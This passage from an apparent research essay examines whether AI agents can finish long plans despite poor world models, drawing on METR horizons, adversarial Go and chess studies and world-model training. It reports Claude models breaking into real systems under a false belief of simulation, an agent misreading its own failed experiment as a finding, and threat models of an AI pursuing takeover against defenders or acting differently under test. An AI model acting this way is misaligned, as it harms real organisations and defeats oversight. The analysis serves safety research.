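The taxi networks inferred their position only from a list of turns, so once they lost track of it, they had no observations to correct the error. Most AI agents now in use can make new observations as they work, for instance by running a program they have written and reading the error message. If Brooks is right, such agents should be able to finish long tasks even when their model of the situation is poor.

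### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of how long a task agents can complete. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time, where length means the time a human expert would need. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled professionals on most of its tasks and has each agent attempt every task six times. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time. For an agent with a horizon of h, the curve has roughly the form

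p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p(t) is the chance of success at a task that takes an expert time t, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b is 1, an agent with a 16-hour horizon has an 80% chance at a four-hour task and a 20% chance at a 64-hour one.

In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR (2026) estimated that the longest horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If that rate has continued, they reached about 28 hours by November 2026. METR's tasks at the time could not have confirmed this, because only 31 of the 228 took people eight hours or more, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. It added that warning in May 2026, when it published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

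Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present METR's latest measurements and warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

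The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR's analysis treats the time humans take on each task as exactly known, although some estimates rest on very few attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for that uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

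Doubling the length of a task also doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an agent than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks.

### What a long horizon doesn't mean

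A 28-hour horizon would not mean that an agent can work alone for 28 hours. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go instead of improving it gradually. Some of their success therefore comes from good first attempts, which limits how much time horizons can support Brooks's view, because an agent that writes working code in one go must already know fairly accurately what the code will do.

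METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. Retrying would help with the mixed third. On the tasks it always failed, the agent could see the results of its commands in every run, so it probably lacked some knowledge or skill that feedback didn't supply.

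METR uses "long task" to mean one that is hard to split among many people, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. Debugging of this kind tests an agent's memory, but it also provides very good feedback, because the agent can run the system after each repair.

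A 50% success rate is also far too low for a plan with many irreversible steps. If each step succeeds half the time, ten steps will all succeed only about one time in a thousand. METR does not publish horizons for 99% reliability, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones. It expects these horizons to show a similar trend, but they could grow quickly and still start out very short.

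### When the agent's notes go wrong

In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) compared an agent's written record of the world with the truth after every step. This directly measured what the agent believed about its surroundings while it worked, which time horizons don't measure.

The researchers built three simulated environments. In the first, the agent must find its way through rooms whose doors may need keys or switches. In the second, it must run software tools in an order that gives each tool the inputs it needs. The third is a puzzle in which it moves objects between rooms and containers to reach a series of sub-goals. The difficulty depends on how many things the agent has to track and how many conditions must hold before it can take an action.

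At each step, the researchers called the same language model three times: to choose an action based on the written record, to update the record from the new observation after the action, and to check the chosen action for mistakes. The agent therefore received feedback from the environment, but the output of its own checks changed neither the action nor the record.

In the puzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, always succeeded when it had 5 things to track. It did less well with 10 and never succeeded with 20 or 40. Each combination of settings had 100 runs of up to 40 steps.

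Song and Cai argue that this drop is too sharp for errors that simply add up, and a simple calculation supports them. If each item the agent had to track added the same small, independent risk, a 97% success rate with five items would fall to about 89% with 20 (0.97 to the fourth power), not to zero. So either the risk per item grew as the agent had more to track, or something else made the larger puzzles harder. The 40-step limit could be part of the explanation if larger puzzles take longer to finish.

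They then examined failed runs near the point where success collapsed, to find out what went wrong first. They counted the record as failed once its average accuracy over recent steps fell below one half. Across the three environments and two models, the record failed before the first invalid action in 71–78% of the runs. In nearly all the others, both happened at the same step. The median lead was two steps.

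Before its first invalid action in the puzzle, Haiku's record deteriorated quickly:

| Steps before the first invalid action | Record correct, on average |
|---|---|
| 3 | 84% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 1 | 51% |
| 0 | 39% |

The median lead was two steps, so at least half of the runs included a valid move or two after the record had become mostly wrong. This slightly supports Brooks's side, because a wrong record did not immediately lead to an invalid move. However, the agent usually had about four actions to choose from, so some of the valid moves may have been luck, and a valid move does not necessarily bring the agent closer to its goal.

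The order of the failures is also partly due to the agent's design. The model call that chose each action relied on the written record, so a false entry could easily lead to an invalid action. An agent that checked a container before reaching into it, as a coding agent can check its files, might have recovered from the same mistake.

Song and Cai chose the puzzle for their main experiments because, in a pilot test, it was the only environment where both models' success rates fell steadily and by at least 20 percentage points between neighbouring difficulty levels. A sharp drop in the puzzle is therefore weak evidence that sharp drops are common. This objection applies less to the finding about which failure comes first, which was similar in all three environments.

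They also conclude that stronger models collapse later, but their estimates don't support this well. GPT-4o mini could track about 19 things before collapsing, while the larger GPT-4o could track about 16. Haiku managed about 14 and Llama 3 (70B) about 10. All four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so we can infer little from these estimates about where today's best agents would fail. The experiment does show that observing the world after every step isn't enough if the agent records the observations badly.

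### A perfect simulator that agents barely used

Some mistakes do too much damage for an agent to learn by making them. The agent could try a risky action in a simulator first, but this helps only if it thinks to do so and understands the result. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this when given a simulator.

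In one example, an agent trapped in a room can either try to break down a metal door or crawl through an air vent. It can't tell by looking which will work, and it may not get a second chance. In a simulator, it would find that the door is too strong and that the vent leads outside.

The researchers gave nine models that can interpret images four kinds of interactive task: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a realistic building, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban puzzles. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so a box in a corner may be stuck for good, and foresight should be especially useful. Without a simulator, GPT-5 solved 6% of the puzzles and GPT-4o solved 2%.

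For these tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so an agent could try an action there and learn exactly what would happen in the original, without risk. Yet most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average with access to the copy. For a separate set of questions about images, the models had access to a video generator instead of a simulator, and it made almost no difference.

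In the experiments, some agents used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and agents misused about 15% of its predictions. Performance fell by up to 5% when agents were allowed or required to use the simulator. Larger GPT models used it less often than smaller ones, apparently because they relied on their own reasoning. The Llama models used it most but gained little.

Qian and colleagues trace most of the failures to what the agents chose to simulate, how they interpreted the results, and how they combined them with the rest of their reasoning. For instance, an agent might simulate only one of its options and learn nothing about the others.

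These models came from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers told them about the simulator but didn't train them to use it. Practice would probably help, and newer models may already do better. But the result is a good reason to doubt that an accurate model of the world by itself gives an agent foresight.

A more realistic simulator doesn't necessarily make a better agent. *World-in-World*, a 2025 benchmark, compared video-generating world models by how often they helped agents complete tasks in simulated environments. Better-looking video did not reliably help more, and it mattered less than whether the video correctly followed the action the agent was considering. For example, an agent deciding whether to turn left needs video of the street on the left, even if the picture is blurry.

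### Real break-ins under a false belief

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. They discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, although it found no attempt at concealment. The models completed many-step tasks while mistaken about something as basic as whether their targets were real. Feedback could show whether each step had worked, but the steps worked equally well on real and simulated targets, so success was not evidence against their false belief. That belief probably made them more dangerous, because an agent that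 thinks it is in a simulation has less reason to hold back. The cases are strong evidence that an agent with a poor world model can still be dangerous. They are weaker evidence about long plans, because people had set the tasks and the models did not have to maintain their access for months against determined opposition.

### Research work without a clear test of success

Agents have more trouble when no test quickly shows whether their work is good. Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, gave agents tasks from its own work, including planning research projects and designing graphics. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements on average and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%, although they scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark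 results.

On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This seriously limits how well they can learn from feedback, because an agent that can't tell whether a draft is good can't reliably improve it by trying again.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same tests, in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then treated these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

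GPT-6 Astra had plenty of feedback in this case. It saw the empty answers promptly, and it could have raised the limit and rerun the experiment. But either incapable models or a badly designed experiment could have produced empty answers, and the agent chose the wrong explanation. A researcher who knew how the limit worked would probably have checked it first.

METR's November update includes similar evidence. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Doing either task well depends on human judgement, so an agent can't check its work by running a program.

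Companies' own data support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with those that OpenAI and Google measured on real work inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios may be wrong, because the comparison uses a general index of AI capabilities to estimate METR horizons that METR had not measured directly. Still, METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

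None of this shows that agents will keep failing the open-ended tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65% in Epoch's October round, so Fable 5.2 improved by 17 percentage points if the two rounds are comparable. Hong and colleagues had also removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. But Fable 5.2's score of 82% is still a failure by Epoch's standard, because someone has to find and correct the remaining mistakes.

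### What agents need besides feedback

METR's software tasks come closest to meeting all four conditions for useful feedback. An agent can usually get a result within minutes, restore an earlier version of the code and try a different approach, and few early choices cause problems it can't undo. The security tests also gave quick feedback on each step. But nobody can fully reverse a break-in to a real system, and the models did not check whether their targets were real.

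Epoch's research tasks were mostly reversible, and an agent could have revised a draft any number of times. But the tasks didn't meet the condition that results be clear, because the agents couldn't reliably judge whether a revision was better. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, the copied environment supplied clear, prompt and harmless results, but many agents didn't try enough actions in it to benefit. Song and Cai's agents received an observation after each step but didn't keep an accurate record of what they had learned.

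These cases suggest that the agent must also interpret and remember its results correctly, which takes some knowledge of the world. GPT-6 Astra needed to know what happens when an answer exceeds its limit, and the Claude models needed to recognise what a real system looks like. An agent can use feedback instead of predicting what will happen, but it still needs a good enough model of the world to understand the results.

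An agent may need only a small model of the world to interpret feedback. A coding agent can interpret an error message without knowing anything about the rest of the economy. If its plan moved from software into politics or laboratory work, the agent would need to know enough about each new field to interpret the results, which would often be slower and more ambiguous.

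## What happens when an opponent looks for the gaps in a model

An agent whose plan involved politics would also face people who wanted to stop it. An opponent can find out which situations the agent's model gets wrong and deliberately bring them about, whereas bad luck, such as roadworks or an engine failure, happens regardless of the model's errors.

Suppose the delivery van can make 1,000 different trips, and its rules fail on one of them. If customers order trips at random, the van has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in 100 orders. A rival who knows about the fault can order that trip and make the van fail at once. If e(s) is the van's error in situation s and p(s) is how often that situation normally comes up, then

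average error = Σ p(s) × e(s)

worst-case error = the largest e(s) among the situations the opponent can bring about

Here the average error is 0.001 and the worst-case error is 1. If the van had ten such faults, repairing nine would cut the average error by 90% but leave the worst-case error at 1.

The rival still has to find the fault. If it knew only that one of the 1,000 trips fails, it would need about 500 orders on average to find that trip, and it might run out of money first. The danger from a gap therefore depends on how easily an opponent can find it.

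### Chess networks against hostile opponents

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) measured the difference between average and worst-case error in chess. They trained 24 networks on lists of moves and tested them for soundness, which means never producing an invalid move after any valid history. An adversary program played White and made only legal moves, while the network played Black. The adversary succeeded if the network made an illegal move or wrongly declared the game over.

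One network learned to predict the next part of the move list from 10 million random games. In random games it hadn't seen before, 99.86% of its moves were legal. At that rate, and if errors were independent, it would make an illegal move in about 6.5% of games of average length. The researchers then had five adversaries play it from 1,000 openings taken from its training games:

| How the adversary chose among its legal moves | Games with any violation | Illegal move | Wrongly declared end |
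|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own favourite | 17% | 6% | 9% |
| At random | 67% | 9% | 16% |
| The move the network considered least likely | 52% | 26% | 4% |
| The move that made the decoded board least accurate | 54% | 13% | 38% |
| The move most likely to provoke an invalid reply | 97% | 45% | 50% |

The strongest adversary looked one move ahead. It tried each of its legal moves, checked how much probability the network would give to an invalid reply, and chose the move that made such a reply most likely.

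The last two columns account for nearly all of the strongest adversary's successes but for only 26 of the 67 percentage points against random moves. The other 41 points may come from violations late in long games. Many of the 24 networks became very unreliable after move 150, the length of the longest games in their training data, and the games against random moves were about twice as long as those against the strongest adversary. Game length may therefore explain much of the 67% figure. If we count only the illegal moves in the breakdown, the strongest adversary was still about five times as successful as random play.

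### Networks trained on human games

Another network, trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess, at first looked much sounder. From familiar openings, the strongest adversary provoked a violation in only about 39% of games. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the network was avoiding trouble by playing good moves, which kept the game close to positions it knew. They tested this by starting games with random legal moves:

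| Adversary's moves | Familiar opening | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own favourite | 29% | 20% | 24% | 35% |
| At random | 11% | 24% | 36% | 50% |
| Least likely | about 7% | 17% | 27% | 37% |
| Least accurate decoded board | about 6% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Most likely to provoke an invalid reply | about 39% | 67% | 79% | 86% |

The network therefore had many gaps that the adversary usually couldn't reach from a normal opening. An opponent who can choose the starting position, or who inherits a strange one, can exploit such gaps much more easily.

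With familiar openings, the network did worse against the moves it rated most likely than against random ones. In most of those failures, it wrongly predicted that the game was over. About 70% of the Lichess games had ended early, usually because a player resigned after a blunder, and the network seems to have somewhat learned to end games early too.

The amount of data also mattered. A network trained on 500,000 high-quality human games broke the rules in 82% of games against an opponent that played random moves. A variant of the strongest adversary, which added up the probabilities of all invalid replies, made this network break the rules in every game, compared with 48% of games for the Lichess network.

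### Why attacking the decoded board worked less well

One of the adversaries used a probe to decode the board from the network and chose moves that made the decoded board as inaccurate as possible. This was expected to cause illegal moves, because the network would be choosing moves while it represented the board inaccurately. The attack did make the decoded board less accurate, but it often led to fewer illegal moves than random play did.

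This probably happened because the networks' moves depended very little on the information the probe was reading. When the random-game network made an illegal move under this attack, the decoded board was accurate enough to rule the move out 86% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity also calculated that the changes to the activations that would most improve the decoded board were almost unrelated to those that would most improve the predicted move.

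They then trained some networks to output the board position as well as predict moves. In the version trained on 10 million random games, the decoded board became almost perfect, but the strongest adversary still succeeded 98% of the time. But the probe that decoded the board read only the network's last layer, so an earlier layer might contain a board that the network does use, as seems to happen in the Othello networks.

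These chess networks only continued lists of moves, without looking ahead or choosing moves to win, so a capable agent that plans might not share their weaknesses.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. Like AlphaZero, it looks ahead with a perfect model of what each move does to the board, but it has to learn which moves are promising and which positions are winning.

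Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to exploit KataGo. Their adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. To plan its moves, it could query KataGo's network for the reply it would make in any position.

The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without lookahead. The researchers blocked the trick with a simple rule and trained another adversary.

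This adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. Although the adversary loses to human amateurs, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a clearly superhuman setting of 4,096 search steps per move. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million search steps per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer.

KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the end, and often until one move before it lost the ring of stones. It saw the whole board and replanned every turn, but by the time it got a result that could have corrected its judgement, it could no longer save the ring. More search helped a little but couldn't make up for a large error in how KataGo judged these positions.

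People could use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an advantage that a human professional would almost always win with. Other players have used similar attacks against several other leading programs.

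### Three defences and their failures

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games by using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the type of network. For each defence, they trained new adversaries against the finished program:

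| Defence | New attack | Program's search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions, 2023 version | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from attack positions, 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from attack positions, 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a small group | 65,536 | 42% |
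| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Elongated ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of network | Ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences withstood the new adversaries, although some made attacks harder. The elongated ring attack, for instance, almost stopped working when the program searched more. Training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it attacked.

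In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly let its opponent capture two stones. A rule against repeating earlier positions then blocked the recapture it needed. KataGo made this mistake even though its network received an input marking the moves this rule forbids.

The different rings look much alike to humans, who can easily defend against all of them, but KataGo's training against one kind carried over poorly to the next. The fragmented van similarly needed a separate correction for each way of arriving at corner E.

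### What causes the weakness

Wang and colleagues compared nearly identical Go positions with and without a closed ring. From layer 26 onwards, a few parts of KataGo's network responded very differently to the two, and training against the attack changed the same parts. This roughly locates the problem but doesn't explain why the network learned to misjudge rings.

One possible cause of the weakness was the network's convolutional design, which builds up a view of the board from small neighbouring areas. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the research by the safety organisation FAR.AI, explains that such a network might have trouble with a ring too large to fit in one of those areas. The researchers hoped a vision transformer would do better because it takes in the whole board at once. They trained one to about the level of top human professionals, but it had the same weakness. Even the original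 adversary, which had never played it, won 2.5% of games at a low search setting.

Tseng and colleagues therefore think self-play is the most likely remaining cause. KataGo learns by playing against itself, so it mostly faces opponents that play the way it does and rarely has to defend a ring. The researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem, and nobody has yet shown that a different training method would.

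### The position in 2025 and 2026

The 2024 study still seems to be the most recent systematic test of defences in Go. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a faster way to look for weaknesses, which searches for situations that an agent handles badly without training an adversary. An opponent who found such situations this way would still have to bring them about.

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). He won the second game by playing steadily to protect that lead. The match therefore provides evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength but little about whether the ring attack still works.

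A month later, the former world champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be hopeless players. He explained that researchers found the method by setting very weak programs against strong ones, and that it works even when the human gives the program nine stones (三言财经, 2026, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*). This sounds like the 2023 attack. A livestream remark is weak evidence about the newest versions of KataGo, but it suggests that leading players don't consider the problem solved.

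### Whether this carries over to real conflicts

An agent carrying out a long plan against people's interests would face security teams, investigators and probably other AI systems, all of which can change their methods when they find something that works. The Go results are evidence that being very capable does not by itself make an agent safe from such opponents. They also raise a problem for a plan that relies on many copies of one AI system, because the copies would share the same gaps and a trick that defeated one might defeat them all.

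But finding the ring attack took a lot of practice against KataGo. The adversary trained for 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the GPU time used to train KataGo. Players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Without further training, their adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People facing an unfamiliar AI system in a real conflict might not get to practice against it at all.

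The company that built the system would be better placed to defend against it, because it would normally have a copy that it could test as often as it liked. Balogh and Jelasity's strongest attack took only about half a minute per game on one high-end chip. But rehearsing an attempted takeover would be much harder, because the company would have to guess the plan and build a realistic setting for it. The tests would also be less informative if the system behaved differently when it could tell it was being tested.

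Another difference is that KataGo didn't learn while it was playing. An agent that kept notes, or that received further training during a conflict, could stop falling for a trick after seeing it a few times. Tseng and colleagues found that training a program to resist any one fixed attack takes little compute compared with finding the attack, and they suggest defences that update as the attacker learns. But KataGo kept losing to new rings after training on many examples of old ones. An agent in a real conflict would have far fewer examples, and it might not survive its first serious defeat.

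Human defenders have gaps too, and an AI system could look for them, so the dangerous AI may be more like the adversary than like KataGo. The adversary played Go poorly, but it beat a far better player because it had a good model of how that player would respond. This is some of the clearest evidence against premise 1 of the sceptical argument, since it shows that an agent can win a long contest with local knowledge of one weakness. Human conquerors have also won while badly mistaken about the societies they fought. But the adversary needed thousands of hours of practice against an opponent that never changed, and an AI system would have trouble getting that kind of practice against a government.

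The Go results therefore matter most for a long, open struggle in which defenders can observe the AI system and try again. They matter less for a plan that stays hidden until its last step, because nobody is choosing situations to make it fail. While the plan is hidden, the model's average error is a better guide to whether it will work.

Researchers could test these readings in a simulated company network. An agent would have to carry out a long task, such as keeping control of a server for several weeks, despite interference. In some runs the interference would be random, and in others human defenders would choose it, limited to the same number and kinds of action. Some defenders would have no preparation, some would study recordings of the agent, and some would practise against a copy of it. The researchers would also vary whether the agent could keep notes from one attack to the next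 and whether it could practise against the defenders' procedures beforehand.

If unprepared defenders stopped the agent much more often than random interference did, the weakness seen in Go would probably carry over to real conflicts. If only defenders who had practised against a copy did so, the outcome would depend largely on who had access to the system beforehand. If the agent recovered after one or two defeats, that would suggest KataGo was unusually easy to exploit because it couldn't learn during play. If the agent gained more from practising than the defenders did, the presence of opponents would be a poor reason to expect a long plan to fail.

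## Whether larger models and reinforcement learning make world models more coherent

Most of the networks that failed coherence tests were small or are now old. If further training tends to produce coherent world models, premise 2 of the sceptical argument will become less true with each generation of models. But a new model usually has more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), more varied data and more reinforcement learning than the last one, so a better score on these tests doesn't show which change helped.

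### Reasons to expect one model or many shortcuts

Increasing a network's size could, by itself, make its world model more or less coherent. A map of the six-corner town needs only 24 entries, whereas the van can attempt more than a million different sequences of ten moves (4¹⁰). A network too small to store a rule for each sequence may learn the map instead, while a larger one has more room for shortcuts. But a larger network can also hold maps that a small one can't, and the extra room might reduce the overlap between stored intersections that made the random-walk taxi network lose track of its location.

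Varied data discourages shortcuts more directly. The fragmented van's rule for corner E would cause an error in training as soon as the record included one trip from B through E to F. But varied data exposes only the shortcuts that fail somewhere in that data. Even the chess network trained on ten million random games had gaps that an adversary could find.

An agent that learns only which action to take doesn't have to learn what the other actions do. To get from A to C, the van has to learn to drive east twice, but not what happens if it tries to go south. Training it to predict the results of its actions would teach it this too, including the results of bad actions. This training does less to make the model consistent, because each prediction is scored separately. The van could correctly predict what happens next when it reaches a corner by one route, get it wrong when it reaches the same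 corner by another, and lose only a little of its score.

Rewarding an agent for finishing tasks is the least direct way to train an accurate world model, because any method that works earns the reward. For example, an agent that always travels to the same destination can perform perfectly by tracking how many blocks are left. Fewer shortcuts work when the agent has many different tasks, and the theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that an agent good at enough of them must have learned the transition probabilities. Reinforcement learning also exposes the agent to situations caused by its own mistakes, although it encounters fewer of them as it improves.

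### From ellipses to gravity

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the 2025 orbit network predicted planets' positions well without learning Newton's law of gravity. They traced part of the problem to how the network received positions. Its designers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and represented each interval by its own list of numbers. These lists started out random, so those for neighbouring intervals were at first no more alike than those for distant ones.

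Training only partly corrected this. The best linear estimate of a planet's position from these numbers explained about 86% of the variation in the true coordinates (R² = 0.86), and a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clusters. Gravity depends on distance, which is hard to calculate from such inaccurate position estimates.

On a simpler problem, a point moving back and forth along a line, Liu and colleagues measured how the unexplained share of the variation depended on the amount of training data, D, and the number of intervals, V:

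1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the data therefore cuts the unexplained share by about 55%, and halving the number of intervals cuts it by about 60%. Using more than about eight numbers to represent each interval didn't improve the map. With 7,000 intervals, 768 numbers worked little better than 32, and possibly worse. But how many numbers represent each interval is only one aspect of a network's size.

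When the network received coordinates as ordinary numbers rather than intervals, it no longer had to learn a map, but small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the positions during training largely solved this because, much as with DAgger, the network learned to continue from slightly wrong positions. It now predicted orbits better than the best version with intervals, but it still hadn't learned gravity. It had learned to fit an ellipse to the positions so far and continue the curve.

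The last change was to show the network only the two most recent positions instead of up to 100. Two positions are a poor basis for fitting a curve, but they are enough for Newton's method. The difference between them gives the planet's velocity, and gravity gives the change in velocity, so for a short time step Δt

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position − (GM/r³) × current position × Δt²

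Here each position is a vector from the sun, r is the planet's current distance from the sun, M is the sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. A linear probe could read the force from the network's activations almost perfectly with two positions (R² ≈ 0.999), but less accurately with 100 (R² ≈ 0.9). The shape of the ellipse was easier to read with 100 positions (R² ≈ 0.998) than with two (R² ≈ 0.9).

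The network that fitted ellipses predicted distant positions more accurately because noise affected it less, so training for accurate prediction didn't favor Newton's law. Its model was coherent, since an ellipse is a consistent description of an orbit, but it would be a poor guide to intervening, because if a rocket pushed the planet, most of the 100 positions would come from its old orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned forces would cope better with unfamiliar situations. Every orbit in their data went around a sun of the same mass, so neither network could learn how a heavier sun would affect a planet.

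The researchers could make the last change only because they already knew that two positions are enough. Agents in the real world often need a long memory. The blind navigation agents, for example, would have been lost if they could remember only two steps. The study is good evidence that a network's design can matter more than its size, but this design won't suit most agents.

### Training agents to predict what their actions do

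In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested prediction training on language models with seven or eight billion parameters. The models first acted in two simulated environments, ALFWorld and τ²-Bench, while the researchers recorded what followed each action. ALFWorld is a text version of household tasks, such as finding a tomato and putting it in the microwave. In τ²-Bench, the agent uses software tools to solve a simulated customer's problem.

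The researchers then trained each model to reason about an action and predict the next observation. A prediction earned a reward of 1 if it was close enough in meaning to the real observation, and 0 otherwise. Completing a task earned no reward. On new cases, the share of predictions that earned the reward rose from 17% to 76% in ALFWorld and from 19% to 74% in τ²-Bench. Human judges, who applied a stricter standard and didn't know which model had made each prediction, found that accuracy rose from 11% to 67% in ALFWorld and from 13% to 61% in τ²-Bench. When a tool in τ²-Bench returned structured data, the model had to predict only which fields the data would contain, not their values, which made the task easier.

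The researchers also measured how many tasks each agent completed:

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 32% |
| Same data, with reward only for well-formed answers | 15% | 32% |
| Reward for correct predictions | 33% | 39% |
| Reward for completing tasks | 81% | 38% |
| Correct predictions first, then completing tasks | 88% | 44% |

Rewarding well-formed answers made almost no difference, so most of the gain in the third row came from learning to predict. The share of invalid tool calls in τ²-Bench also fell from 25% to 9%.

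The ALFWorld results show that prediction and success can be only loosely connected. An agent that predicted about three quarters of results correctly completed only a third of its tasks, while training on task reward alone brought success to 81%. That training may also have improved predictions, but the success rate doesn't prove it did.

How the model was taught to predict also mattered. When Yu and colleagues trained the model to reproduce the exact wording of each observation, its success in ALFWorld fell to 3%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, did get good results from this kind of training by following it with expert demonstrations. At each step of a demonstration, their agents also tried other actions and learned to predict the results, such as the error message after entering an invalid date. They tested three models in eight environments,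 and all 24 combinations scored higher than with imitation of the expert alone, by 1 to 18 points.

For the largest of the three models, with eight billion parameters, success in ALFWorld rose from 81% to 86% on familiar kinds of task and from 63% to 78% on unfamiliar ones. One would expect a larger gain on unfamiliar tasks if the agent had learned how the environment works and not just more of the expert's routes. But on unfamiliar tasks in BFCL, which tests the use of software tools, the same model improved only from 6.7% to 7.6%. Zhang and colleagues also found that the prediction method improved steadily as agents tried more alternatives at each step, which suggests that part of the benefit came from variety.

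### Separating prediction, reward and size

In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models on task reward and on predicting the results of actions together. A 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded at 70% of ALFWorld tasks with task reward alone and 78% with both. When they shuffled the data so that actions no longer matched their results, success was only 72%, so most of the benefit came from learning what particular actions do.

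Prediction helped most when the agent could learn little from reward. A three-billion-parameter model almost never succeeded in WebShop, a simulated online shop, so it earned almost no reward to learn from. Adding prediction raised its success from 4% to 62%. In another family of models, the gain in WebShop shrank with model size, from 8 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 4 at 7 billion and 2 at 14 billion. Larger models may already know more about how online shops work, or they may have less room to improve.

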